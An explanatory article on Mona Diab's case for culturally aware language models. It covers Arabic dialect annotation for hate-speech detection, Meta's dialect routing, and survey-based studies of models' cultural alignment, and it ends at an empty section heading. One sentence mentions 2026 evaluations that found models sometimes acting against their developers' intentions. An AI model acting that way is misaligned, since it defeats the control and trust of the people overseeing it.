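# Mona Diab's case for multilingual and culturally aware language models

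## What Diab argues and why

Mona Diab is an Egyptian-American computational linguist. She became director of the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in August 2023, and was previously lead responsible AI scientist at Meta. She argues that a few companies build language technology around English and Western norms, which harms people elsewhere through errors and by imposing values they had no say in choosing. She wants developers to address these problems while they are still designing a system.

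Diab studied computer science at the American University in Cairo and Egyptology at Helwan University, then finished a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2003. She writes in *NLP Initiatives*, a page about her own work, that she, Nizar Habash and Owen Rambow founded a group at Columbia University in June 2005 to model Arabic dialects. At home, Arabic speakers ordinarily use a regional variety, such as Egyptian or Moroccan, rather than Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news, law and schooling. Many of these varieties are not mutually intelligible. A program that handles only the formal language therefore misses most of what Arabic speakers say.

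Diab later led a project on conversational software at Amazon, and at Meta she pressed the company to stop treating Arabic as a single language. AAST, the Arab League's academy for science and maritime transport, still introduced her as the institute's director at a conference in Cairo in February 2025.

### How a model picks up assumptions

Chatbots are built on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Developers run a model over a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the word that comes next. The model's output about what a family is or when people eat dinner follows patterns in that writing, not rules that someone wrote.

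Suppose nine in ten passages about weekends in the training text treat Saturday and Sunday as the days off. Training pushes the model's probability for that meaning towards 90 percent. A chatbot set to give its likeliest answer will then give it nearly every time, even to a user in Cairo, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. The other usage rarely appears in the answers, although it was in the training text. Mentioning Egypt in the question can shift the probabilities, but only if the training text included enough about Egypt.

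Assumptions also enter a model through annotation, in which people label examples. Annotators mark a post as hateful or benign, or pick the better of two chatbot replies, and developers train the model to match those choices. Whoever hires the annotators and writes their instructions strongly influences what the model treats as rude or as sensible advice.

Developers then score the resulting model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If the benchmark is in English, a model can fail badly in Amharic without lowering its score.

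These problems are worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing systems. Even widely spoken languages can be low-resource. Hausa and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers but far less online text than Dutch. An Arabic variety can also be low-resource, even though text in formal Arabic is plentiful.

### The argument, step by step

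Diab starts with who can afford to build large language models. In *Ethical by Design*, an interview with Mills and Murray (2024) for a magazine of the American University in Cairo, she said that Silicon Valley "predominantly defines the value systems of large language models" because its firms have the means to build at scale. She called the result a form of hegemony and set it in the context of colonialism and imperialism.

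The remedy for the models' cultural bias depends on its cause. If the bias comes mainly from the training text, the remedy is more and better data, because an Egyptian company training on the same web pages would end up with much the same model. If it comes mainly from the instructions and choices of the people in charge, it matters a great deal who owns the models. Diab's emphasis on having the means to build models suggests the second cause, though her remedies address both.

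Diab's account of where AI is developed is slightly out of date. In AAST's *Talks Abstracts*, from the 2025 Cairo conference, another speaker argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a cheap and capable model, has shown that leadership in AI is no longer confined to Silicon Valley. This does little to weaken Diab's point, since a user in Cairo has no more say over a model made in China than over one made in California.

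When Diab was appointed in 2023, she said in Carnegie Mellon University's *New LTI Director To Pursue Responsible AI at CMU* that, as a Muslim and an Arab, she was "concerned that a lot of this technology is going to be adopted blindly". In the 2024 interview she gave examples: voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and machine translation, which many people assume they can always rely on.

Diab offered no figures for how common this trust is, but it is plausible. She also said that Google Translate in general does "a phenomenal job", and someone who has had good results with French has little reason to doubt a translation from Somali. They also cannot easily check it, because they probably cannot read the original.

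Diab told Mills and Murray that the errors occur in languages with little online material for a system to learn from. She mentioned courtrooms among the places where people now depend on such tools. A mistranslated sentence there could change what a witness appears to admit, without the judge or the witness being able to notice. This is a worry about where the tools are going, and she did not cite a case in which it had happened.

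Others have since described the same failures. *Multilingual and Multicultural Fault Lines*, a 2025 workshop talk, cited real-world cases and benchmark results in which models did worse on non-dominant languages and dialects. The failures included dangerous mistranslations. In *Towards Inclusive AI*, Zhang reported substantial gaps between languages in large-scale evaluations on real-world text, and wrote that development still focused on a few high-resource languages.

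In a survey for the AI company Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), many people reported having to switch from their main language to English to use AI at all. Cohere has an interest in that finding because it sells multilingual models, but the finding is consistent with the other two.

Diab concludes from these steps that language models need cultural awareness from the start. She bases this on what she saw happen with social media. Carnegie Mellon University paraphrased her as saying that Western-built platforms spread to countries whose cultural nuances they could not accommodate, and that harm followed.

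The case for starting early seems strongest for data and annotation. Developers often patch finished systems, and Diab has tested such a patch in her work comparing models' answers with those of Egyptians and Americans, but a patch can only draw on what a model already contains. If nobody collected text in a language variety or hired annotators who speak it, a carefully worded instruction will not supply the missing knowledge. The case seems weaker for things like tone, which developers can easily adjust later.

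### What she means by harm

The word Diab uses most is "responsible", which for her covers security, privacy and accountability as well as diversity and inclusion. The dangers she describes in detail are narrower: someone acts on a wrong translation, a platform misses hate speech in a language variety its software handles badly or flags a harmless post as hateful, or a model presents one society's values to everyone as if they were neutral. On her account, a "safe" language technology would have to avoid these dangers.

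These harms affect people using ordinary products, and a model does not need to be especially capable to cause them. In these interviews and talks, Diab takes no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The remark in the 2024 interview that people should worry less about "killer robots" and more about bias and exclusion came from the other interviewee, the AI philosopher Aliah Yacoub.

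### Her remedies

Diab's main remedy is education. Computer science courses already teach computational thinking (breaking a problem into steps a machine can carry out) and critical thinking. She wants to add what she calls responsible thinking, the habit of considering social effects from the start of technical work. She told Mills and Murray that she had gone back to a university so that students would start their jobs with social responsibility already in mind, instead of taking it up later as a remedial measure.

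Diab hopes the habit will spread as graduates take jobs in industry and academia. Her institute had 461 students when she took over, enough to make this a plausible way to spread it. She gave no evidence on whether graduates still apply the training when they face an employer's deadlines.

Diab recognizes that individual good habits are not enough if the field rewards something else. In *Towards a Responsible NLP*, a seminar she gave in May 2023 while still at Meta, she asked whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were losing their soul in the race to top leaderboards and build the largest model. She promised more questions than answers, and invited industry, government and civil society to join academics in working on them. Her concern applies directly to the choice of language, since a researcher who wants a high rank on an English leaderboard gains nothing by spending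 a year on Sudanese Arabic.

Diab also wants computer scientists to work with anthropologists, sociologists and ethicists, who can help engineers see a problem from different cultural points of view. She thinks the social sciences would benefit too. When she later criticized cultural benchmarks, she made this a specific demand about who designs the tests.

Diab also proposes that developers build and judge systems together with the people who will use them. "It's in our interest to learn from them", she said in the Carnegie Mellon University announcement, "and assess the success of our systems with them". This is probably the most demanding of her proposals, because developers would no longer decide alone what counts as working. It also raises the question of who speaks for a population.

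In Cairo in 2025, AAST's *Arab Dialogue Circle on "Artificial Intelligence in the Arab World"* set out to produce a document proposing AI legislation in line with "authentic Arab values", a phrase that implies one agreed set. Diab was a keynote speaker in the session on ethics. The abstract that is probably hers (it is unsigned but matches her place in the running order) instead called for models that fit the values and "diverse needs of their users". A government's account of its citizens' values can differ greatly from the citizens' own answers, so evaluation with the people served is only meaningful if it includes the citizens themselves.

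Diab's last remedy is to let people do science in their own languages. She argues that people are more creative in their native language, and that wider access would therefore produce new algorithms and approaches as well as more readers. She told Mills and Murray that she did not want to replace English as the central language of science.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in Diab's field, turned 60 in 2022. Diab and Martha Yifru, who chaired diversity and inclusion for that year's conference, launched an initiative called 60-60 to make the field's research available in 60 languages. They asked readers to imagine an Uzbek high school student reading research papers in Uzbek.

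The team machine-translated about 10,000 paper titles and abstracts from 2017 to 2021, plus some 1,300 from the 2022 conference, into the 60 languages. It also picked out the 4,234 most frequent technical terms from 71,000 papers, with five example sentences for each. The term list matters because it is hard to write a thesis on parsing or training data in a language that has no settled words for them. At the conference, talks had captions in English and Spanish, and the plenary sessions were available a day later with subtitles and dubbing in more languages.

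The initiative ran into the problem it was meant to help with. Human translators produced reference versions of only 100 titles and abstracts, in 20 languages, and the team measured machine translation quality for those 20. They included Swahili but not Amharic, Hausa, Somali or Tibetan, the sort of languages for which machine output should be worst if Diab's argument is right. The project, which aimed to reduce the dominance of English, also relied heavily on large technology companies. The Chinese company Baidu did most of the translating, and Google and Amazon were among the other suppliers.

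Diab and Yifru openly said that this was only a start. Their aims for the 2023 conference included translating the society's entire archive of papers into all 60 languages, and they asked for volunteers. In early 2024, Diab was still inviting students to join.

### Her optimism

Diab ended the 2024 interview by calling herself an optimist because human agency controls the technology: "As much as we are good, the technology will be good". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of what she says. If a few firms set the values of models and everyone else adopts them on trust, then very few humans control the technology, and the goodness of anyone else, such as a teacher in Aswan, has no effect on it.

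Goodness is also not quite what her own examples require. An engineer who treats Arabic as one language may mean no harm and simply not know better. Evaluations in 2026 raised a different problem, as they found models that sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. Her optimism is easier to defend as a claim about responsibility, because people chose which languages to collect, whom to hire as annotators and what to test, and they could choose differently.

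## Arabic dialects and the detection of hate speech

While at Meta, Diab and her colleague Stevie Bergman studied how the choice of annotators affects a system's labels. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) compares how annotators in Morocco and experts on each of ten Arab countries labelled the same Facebook posts for hate speech. The annotators in Morocco agreed with the experts most on Moroccan posts, which they also judged more leniently than posts from almost any other country.

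### Why Arabic is a hard case

More than 420 million people speak Arabic, which Bergman and Diab describe as a family of languages. They say Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is used alongside spoken varieties, a situation linguists call diglossia. Developers have much more MSA text to train on because it is the shared written form, but tools built for it work best for people with more schooling.

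Spoken varieties of Arabic have no standard spelling. Two people in Tunis may spell the same word differently, and a program that has learned one spelling can miss the other. Many people also switch languages mid-sentence. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes the added difficulty that people often type Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, a style called Arabizi.

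The worst problem for hate-speech detection is probably that words change meaning from country to country. *Zamel* is a slur in Morocco, but in Yemen it is a type of singing that has become popular during the war there. A Levantine phrase that wishes someone good health means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic. An annotator who knows only the Moroccan meanings could easily delete a Yemeni's post about a song.

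### The ten-country study

Bergman and Diab drew about 3,000 items per country from a dataset for testing hate-speech classifiers, programs that label posts as hateful or benign. The countries were Algeria, Morocco, Libya, Syria, Iraq, Lebanon, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Yemen. All the items were in Arabic script, so the results do not cover Arabizi.

Annotators living in Morocco had already labelled the items. Experts with native fluency in each country's variety then removed items that were not Arabic or came from another country, and labelled the rest "delete" (hateful) or "ignore" (benign) under a set of guidelines. They judged 74% of the Arabic items in the Saudi set to be non-Saudi. Based on the paper's figures, about 350 Saudi items remained, compared with about 2,400 Iraqi ones.

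Most of the content in every country's set was in the local dialect. The share of Modern Standard Arabic was highest in the Saudi (31%) and Algerian (27%) sets. These figures support Diab's complaint that a system for formal Arabic misses most of what people write to each other.

The annotators in Morocco matched the experts' labels on 87% of Moroccan items, their best result for any country. Bergman and Diab give no figure for the other nine countries, so the size of this advantage is unknown. A drop to 85% elsewhere would hardly matter, but 60% would be alarming because guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time.

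Part of the annotators' 87% score for Morocco may also be unrelated to familiarity. The experts on Morocco agreed with one another 92% of the time, the highest rate in the study, while the experts on Egypt agreed only 64% of the time. If Egyptians often disagree about a post, a Moroccan who disagrees with one of them has not necessarily misunderstood it. Bergman and Diab had several experts settle difficult cases, which probably made the final labels more consistent, but Moroccan posts may still have been easier to judge. A fairer test would compare the annotators' score in each country with the experts' agreement there, a gap of only five points for Morocco.

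### Measuring leniency

An accuracy score does not distinguish between deleting harmless posts and leaving hateful ones up. Bergman and Diab used signal detection theory, a model of how people decide when the evidence is unclear, to find out which of these errors the annotators were more prone to.

In the model, each post gives an annotator an impression of how hateful it is. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for benign posts and another, higher on the scale, for hateful posts. The annotator deletes every post whose impression exceeds a threshold, which is higher for lenient annotators.

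As an invented example, suppose that benign posts centre on 0 and hateful posts on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is *t*, the share of benign posts deleted is 1 − Φ(*t*), and the share of hateful posts deleted is 1 − Φ(*t* − 2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Moving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 has these effects:

| Threshold | Benign posts deleted | Hateful posts deleted |
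|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% |

Because hateful posts are rare, the stricter threshold adds more wrongful deletions than correct ones. If 100 posts in 1,000 are hateful, it catches 9 more of them but wrongly deletes about 135 more harmless posts.

Researchers infer the threshold from how often annotators delete posts that experts consider benign and how often they delete posts that experts consider hateful.

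Bergman and Diab did this for each country and found that the annotators in Morocco were more lenient towards Moroccan content than towards content from eight of the other nine countries, by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Saudi Arabia, perhaps because the Saudi set was small, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Its large share of MSA is a less convincing explanation, because the Algerian set had nearly as much and the annotators were still stricter on it.

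### Misunderstanding or strictness towards outsiders

Bergman and Diab suggest two explanations for the result. Annotators may miss the sarcasm or idiom that makes a foreign post harmless. Or they may give the benefit of the doubt only to members of their own group.

A difference in thresholds is consistent with both readings. Suppose that unfamiliar wording makes every post seem half a point more hateful, while the annotator's threshold stays at 1. Benign posts now average 0.5 and hateful posts 2.5, so the annotator deletes 31% of the benign posts and 93% of the hateful ones. A threshold of 0.5 produced the same rates before.

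A single group of annotators also can't be used to separate misunderstanding from bias against outsiders. People in Morocco, for example, best understand posts by their own group. Annotators from several countries would help. Syrians and Lebanese speak closely related varieties, so if Syrian annotators were strict with Lebanese posts, bias would be the likelier cause. The distinction matters because language tests can screen out annotators who would misunderstand a post, but not fluent ones who judge foreigners harshly.

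The leniency could be an argument against letting people review content in their own variety if it meant that they excused real hatred. Bergman and Diab reject this argument, partly because the annotators were most accurate on Moroccan content. Their position is reasonable, although it relies on the 87% figure.

Other research gives more support for matching annotators to varieties of Arabic. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Ibrahim Abu Farha and Walid Magdy in which annotators identified sarcasm more accurately in their own dialect. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater also ran a broader test on 15 public datasets whose creators had assigned sentences to Arabic speakers at random. They scored each sentence from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal) and checked how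 often all its annotators chose the same label. Twelve of the datasets covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm or offensive language, and in eight of those, agreement fell markedly as sentences became more dialectal.

Annotators who agree can still be wrong, however. Keleg and colleagues point out that annotators can agree that a sentence is offensive because they recognize one insult, without understanding the rest. This is a particular danger with hate speech, since the insult may be part of a joke or a quotation.

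### The playbook

Bergman and Diab turned what they learned into eight recommendations for anyone building a dataset in a language with many varieties:

1. Collect text that represents the people who will use the system, and refresh it as events change.
2. Write training materials and design an interface that annotators understand. In their own study, they replaced the English abbreviation "MSA" with the Arabic term for it.
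3. Hire annotators who represent the users and know both the language and the context.
4. Test that knowledge for each variety. Many Arabic speakers follow Egyptian from films and television but miss its nuances, and most ready-made tests cover only MSA.
5. Route each item to someone with the right expertise, at least by broad dialect group and by country where politics matters.
6. Let annotators skip or redirect items that reach them by mistake.
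7. Audit the labels for accuracy and bias, with several experts checking difficult cases.
8. Protect annotators' well-being with rest periods and psychological support, especially given the high rates of post-traumatic stress in the Arab world.

Most of these recommendations are uncontroversial, and Bergman and Diab acknowledge that they may seem obvious. They are also expensive to follow, because a developer can always divide a language further by region, age or social group, with no natural stopping point. Bergman and Diab's answer, the hardest choice in the playbook, is that developers who cannot afford good annotation for every variety should cover fewer varieties.

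This conflicts with the wish to bring language technology to more people, which Diab shares. Her 60-60 initiative relied on machine translation of paper titles and abstracts to reach so many languages. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience building multilingual models at Cohere to argue that the benefits of adding translated and machine-generated text for rare languages outweigh the harm from its lower quality.

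The two positions are easier to reconcile if one considers what the data is for. A model can learn something useful from a clumsy translation, and a reader can often guess what a badly translated title means. But a wrong hate-speech label can cause someone to lose a post or account, and a wrong label in a test set keeps the developer from seeing the error. Peppin and colleagues also want people to correct the translations in important test sets. For labels that determine what people may say, Bergman and Diab's priority seems right.

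Their advice works less well for a company already operating in a country. Researchers can leave Sudanese Arabic out of a dataset and say so, but if Facebook dropped it from moderation, Sudanese people would keep posting and hateful posts would stay up. The company would have to pay for better annotation or accept one kind of error or the other.

To reduce the cost, Keleg and colleagues suggest reserving the scarce specialists for strongly dialectal sentences, since speakers of any variety can label text close to MSA. Software can also identify the dialect of strongly dialectal sentences more easily. The saving would be large for news comments but smaller for the Facebook posts that Bergman and Diab studied, which were mostly in local varieties.

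### Did her work change Meta?

In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University, Diab's new employer, credited her with changing how Meta handled Arabic. It said the change had improved translations, the identification of hate speech and the user experience, but gave no figures. Other evidence confirms that Meta changed its approach, but not how much the results improved or how much of the credit is hers.

Meta was already under pressure over its moderation of Arabic in October 2021, when it told the Associated Press that it still had more work to do (Israel Hayom, 2021).

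In one early change, made after an audit, Meta removed *zamel* from its slur list for the whole Arabic market on 23 February 2022 but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described the change in a case about a post with pictures of derogatory Arabic words. Meta's moderators had repeatedly reversed one another over five reviews of that post. According to CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law, all of them were fluent in Arabic. Dialect was probably not the only difficulty, since they also had to decide when a post may legitimately contain a slur.

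The Oversight Board recommended that Meta translate its internal guidance into the dialects its moderators use. Meta declined, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*.

The fullest outside review came in September 2022 from BSR, a consultancy that Meta had commissioned to examine its conduct during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It suggested that posts may not have reached reviewers who understood their dialect, and that classifiers probably made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, partly because they had learned from labels by reviewers who did not understand it. Bergman and Diab had warned of this danger, that annotators' mistakes would spread through the software trained on their labels. BSR did not measure how much each cause contributed, but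 asked Meta to investigate both.

BSR advised Meta to "continue" developing ways to route Arabic by dialect, which suggests the work had begun before the review. Meta (2022) replied that it had done research on routing and was experimenting with software to identify dialects. That fits Diab's work at the company, but Meta did not name any researcher or study.

Meta was slow to introduce dialect routing. Meta (2023) reported that an internal assessment, which included two years of data, supported routing the most serious content by dialect, but that this would require a fundamental change in its systems. A year later, Meta (2024) still listed the work as in progress. In October 2024, civil society groups complained in an open letter that too little had been done (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024). Meta (2025) reported that it launched the routing system in November 2024, giving priority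 to the moderators most likely to understand a post's dialect.

Elswah's interviews from the spring of 2024 describe moderation before the launch. Moderators for Meta and TikTok said they received content from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, and that this often led to errors. One TikTok moderator had to review about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each, which left little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. Elswah interviewed only six moderators, but their accounts are consistent with Meta's updates.

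The university's claim about hate speech therefore came 15 months before Meta had dialect routing in place. Other improvements, such as better classifiers, may have come earlier. In its updates on routing, Meta gives no accuracy figures from before or after the launch and says only that it expects fewer errors. Diab probably influenced the company, since she was recommending dialect routing from inside its responsible AI team, but BSR was also pressing for it.

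### Dialect safety in 2026

Chatbots add a new version of the problem because they need to recognize and refuse harmful requests in any variety of Arabic. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 24,051 prompts in six varieties: Modern Standard Arabic, Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan. Regional teams of annotators wrote both harmful and benign prompts across seven categories of harm, including hate speech, fraud and self-harm.

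Zaghouani and colleagues first tested programs that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant items a program catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier, previously trained on about a billion dialectal Arabic tweets, scored at least 0.95 on every variety except Moroccan, where it scored 0.85. In identifying the type of harm, it scored 0.92 on Egyptian and 0.69 on Moroccan.

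The benchmark contains more than twice as many Moroccan prompts as Algerian ones, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main reason the classifier did worse on Moroccan. Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that its earlier training included too little text from the Maghreb. This may be right, but it does not explain why the classifier did better on Algerian, which is also a Maghrebi variety.

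They then gave 500 harmful prompts to seven models and had another model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are encouraging, although several of the seven models they describe as frontier models, including GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B, are small or old.

The true rates of unsafe replies are probably higher, because GPT-5.2, which judged the replies, tended to miss unsafe ones. A human annotator checked 242 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 77.7% of them. Zaghouani and colleagues therefore call their estimates conservative. Given this error rate, a difference of a few replies between two models is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

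Peppin and colleagues had described this difficulty in 2025. Developers increasingly use models to grade other models, but the graders are likely to be less reliable in languages with little data, which makes progress there harder to measure. They also reported that safety work still focused mainly on English, and cited a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Better methods can narrow the gap. When Cohere's researchers trained a multilingual model on examples of safe refusals, human experts judged that its harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell by 78–89%.

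The new benchmark leaves out Gulf, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian and Libyan Arabic, so a classifier that treated every Yemeni mention of *zamel* as a slur would score no worse on it. The test of the seven models also used only harmful prompts, so it could not detect a chatbot that refuses harmless requests because it misreads the dialect. Such refusals are the chatbot equivalent of the wrongful deletions in Bergman and Diab's study.

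## Comparing models' answers with those of Egyptians and Americans

Diab and three colleagues, one of them an anthropologist, tested her claim that language models carry Western values by giving four models survey questions that Egyptians and Americans had already answered. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) reports that all four matched Americans' answers better than Egyptians'. The paper defines "cultural alignment" as how closely a model's survey answers match those of real people in a given population.

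### How the study worked

The Egyptians' and Americans' answers came from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to samples of people around the world. Its latest round, from 2017 to 2021, covered 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose 30 of the survey's 259 questions, on topics such as trust in institutions, politics, security, migration and religion.

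They then paired each of 303 Egyptians with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Otherwise, a difference in age or schooling between the two samples could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

For each person, the model received a persona, a short description of someone to answer as. One persona was a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The model had to answer as he would by picking one numbered option.

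Models can give different answers when a question is reworded, or even when it is repeated word for word. The team therefore used four phrasings of each question in both English and Modern Standard Arabic, sampled five answers to each phrasing and took the majority answer. This produced about 182,000 sampled answers per model for each country and language.

The four models, all now obsolete, were GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and three smaller ones. LLaMA-2-Chat was trained mostly on English text, AceGPT-Chat was a version of LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0-XXL was trained on a wider mixture of languages.

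### Scoring an answer

The hard score is the share of answers that exactly match the real person's. The soft score gives partial credit when the options have an order, such as from "very important" to "not at all important". If the model picks option *m*, the person picked option *p* and there are *n* options, the soft score is

1 − |*m* − *p*| / (*n* − 1)

If the model picks 2 and the person picked 3 on a four-option scale, the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Answers at opposite ends of the scale score 0 on both. Where the options have no order, or the person said "don't know", the soft score also requires an exact match.

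AlKhamissi and colleagues dropped every item on which the paired Egyptian and American gave the same answer. A model could match both people on such an item without any information about how the two countries differ.

### What they found

On average, the models' soft scores were 47.16 out of 100 for Egypt and 59.07 for the United States. The hard scores were 27.03 and 33.78. The soft scores for each model and language were:

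| Model | Egypt, asked in English | Egypt, asked in Arabic | US, asked in English | US, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT came about three points closer to the Egyptians when asked in Arabic. LLaMA-2 moved further away, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to the shortage of Arabic in its training. The other exception was mT0, which matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. The researchers suspect that a model of fixed size does worse in each language as it covers more languages.

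The language effect depends on which items are included. When the team put the dropped items back, GPT-3.5 scored only 0.76 points higher on Egypt in Arabic (53.45) than in English (52.69).

AceGPT is a version of LLaMA-2 with extra training, so comparing the two gives the clearest evidence about the effect of training data. AceGPT scored almost five points higher than LLaMA-2 at matching Egyptians' answers when asked in Arabic, but more than nine points lower at matching Americans' answers when asked in English. The extra training narrowed the gap between the countries mainly by making the model worse at imitating Americans.

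Scores were also lower for poorer and less educated personas, and somewhat lower for women and younger people. This fits Diab's concern that models serve people with little online presence badly, but the evidence on education is limited because only 7 of the 303 personas had the lowest level of schooling. Also, only 3 of the Egyptian personas came from Aswan, the southern city the team had used as its example of a place models would represent poorly.

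### Were the models better than guessing?

The models' average score of 47 for Egypt is weak evidence of any knowledge of Egyptians, because random guessing would probably score about the same. The appendices give no score for random guessing, but on any question with ordered options, a random choice earns an average soft score of at least 50. With four options, it averages 50 if the person chose either end of the scale and 67 if they chose one of the middle options. Unordered questions and "don't know" answers lower the average, so the exact baseline for these 30 questions is unclear.

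Cautious answers could also partly explain why the models matched Americans more closely than Egyptians. A model that always picks a middle option will be closer to whichever population gives more moderate answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that other models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of most scales.

No model could score 100, because two people with the same six traits often disagree. It would have helped to know how well one Egyptian's answers predict those of another with the same traits, since that is roughly the best a model could do.

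The questions are also a problem, because the team did not have the survey interviewers' exact wording and had ChatGPT write the four phrasings from a description. One of the resulting questions asks whether the presence of neighbours of a different race is "not mentioned in your neighborhood". In the real survey, people name groups they would not want as neighbours, and "not mentioned" is the code for a group they left out. The model and the people surveyed were therefore answering different questions on items like this.

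The study also covers only two countries and one survey. It used Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected Egyptian Arabic to work better in a model trained on enough of it, but they did not test this.

### Anthropological prompting

The team also tried to improve the answers without retraining a model, using a method called anthropological prompting. They added a short anthropology lesson before the persona, explaining that insiders and outsiders see a culture differently, that class, family, age and place shape people's answers, and that no culture is better than another. The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning about the person before choosing an option.

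They tested this on GPT-3.5 in English, comparing its answers with those of the Egyptians. The soft score rose from 0.483 to 0.510 and the hard score from 0.244 to 0.284. Scores also became more even across classes and levels of education. The ordinary prompt had the advantage of a majority vote over five answers, while the new one produced a single answer.

The gain is about as large as that from asking GPT-3.5 in Arabic, and the model still scores far lower on Egyptians than on Americans. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the anthropology lesson, because models often do better when they reason before answering, and the team did not test a prompt that asked for reasoning without the lesson.

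### Newer models

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) present the clearest challenge to the idea that better multilingual training will fix the problem in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They tested three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The prompts named no country, because users rarely state their nationality. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic, then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the real share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

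Gemma models with better language skills matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models this held only for English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local opinion less well. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion when asked in Dutch, but none was closer to American opinion when asked in Portuguese. How consistently a model took the same stance on a topic predicted its alignment with local opinion better than its language skills did.

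None of this evidence is about Arabic, and Danish and Dutch speakers are better served online than most. But if a model can write fluent Dutch without its answers reflecting Dutch opinions, there is little reason to expect fluent Arabic answers to reflect Egyptian opinions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such surveys measure anything stable. They found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also adapted the prompt from Diab's study for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. When software optimized the prompts, the ratio fell to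 1.94.

These ratios probably overstate the failure. A country's average can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one, so even a well-informed model would look extreme. The sensitivity to format is harder to dismiss and is a reason to distrust differences of two or three points, like those in the 2024 study.

More recent models do much better once the prompt names a country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries, including Egypt and the United States. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each option, then placed the results on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

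The models' average distance from a country's latest surveyed position was between 0.15 and 0.24 when the country was named, and between 0.49 and 0.62 when no country was named. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map, so the models' default answers were a worse guide to a country's position than assuming it was average.

Estimating a national average is much easier than predicting one person's answer, and the models' training data may have included published survey results. Their estimates were also dated, matching surveys taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Even so, leading models now contain a fair amount of information about what people outside the West think. Diab's criticism now applies mainly to how they answer when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

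In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a question in the local language is enough to make a model answer like local people. They gave 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and measured how far each answer was from the distribution of people's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from English to the local language made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking how someone from the country would answer helped all four, and cut GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270. For three of them, it also worked better than telling the model to answer as if it came from the country, a method closer to the one Diab's team used.

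This does not quite contradict the 2024 result, because Diab's team named Egypt in both languages, while Wedgwood and colleagues named no country when they tested language alone. Other evidence on language is mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the prompt's language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions.

Egypt was among the countries where naming the place helped the models most. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models have coarse but useful information about societies that differ visibly from English-speaking ones, especially in religion. All four models did worse on questions about trust in institutions and about democracy.

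### Building a model for Egyptians and Moroccans

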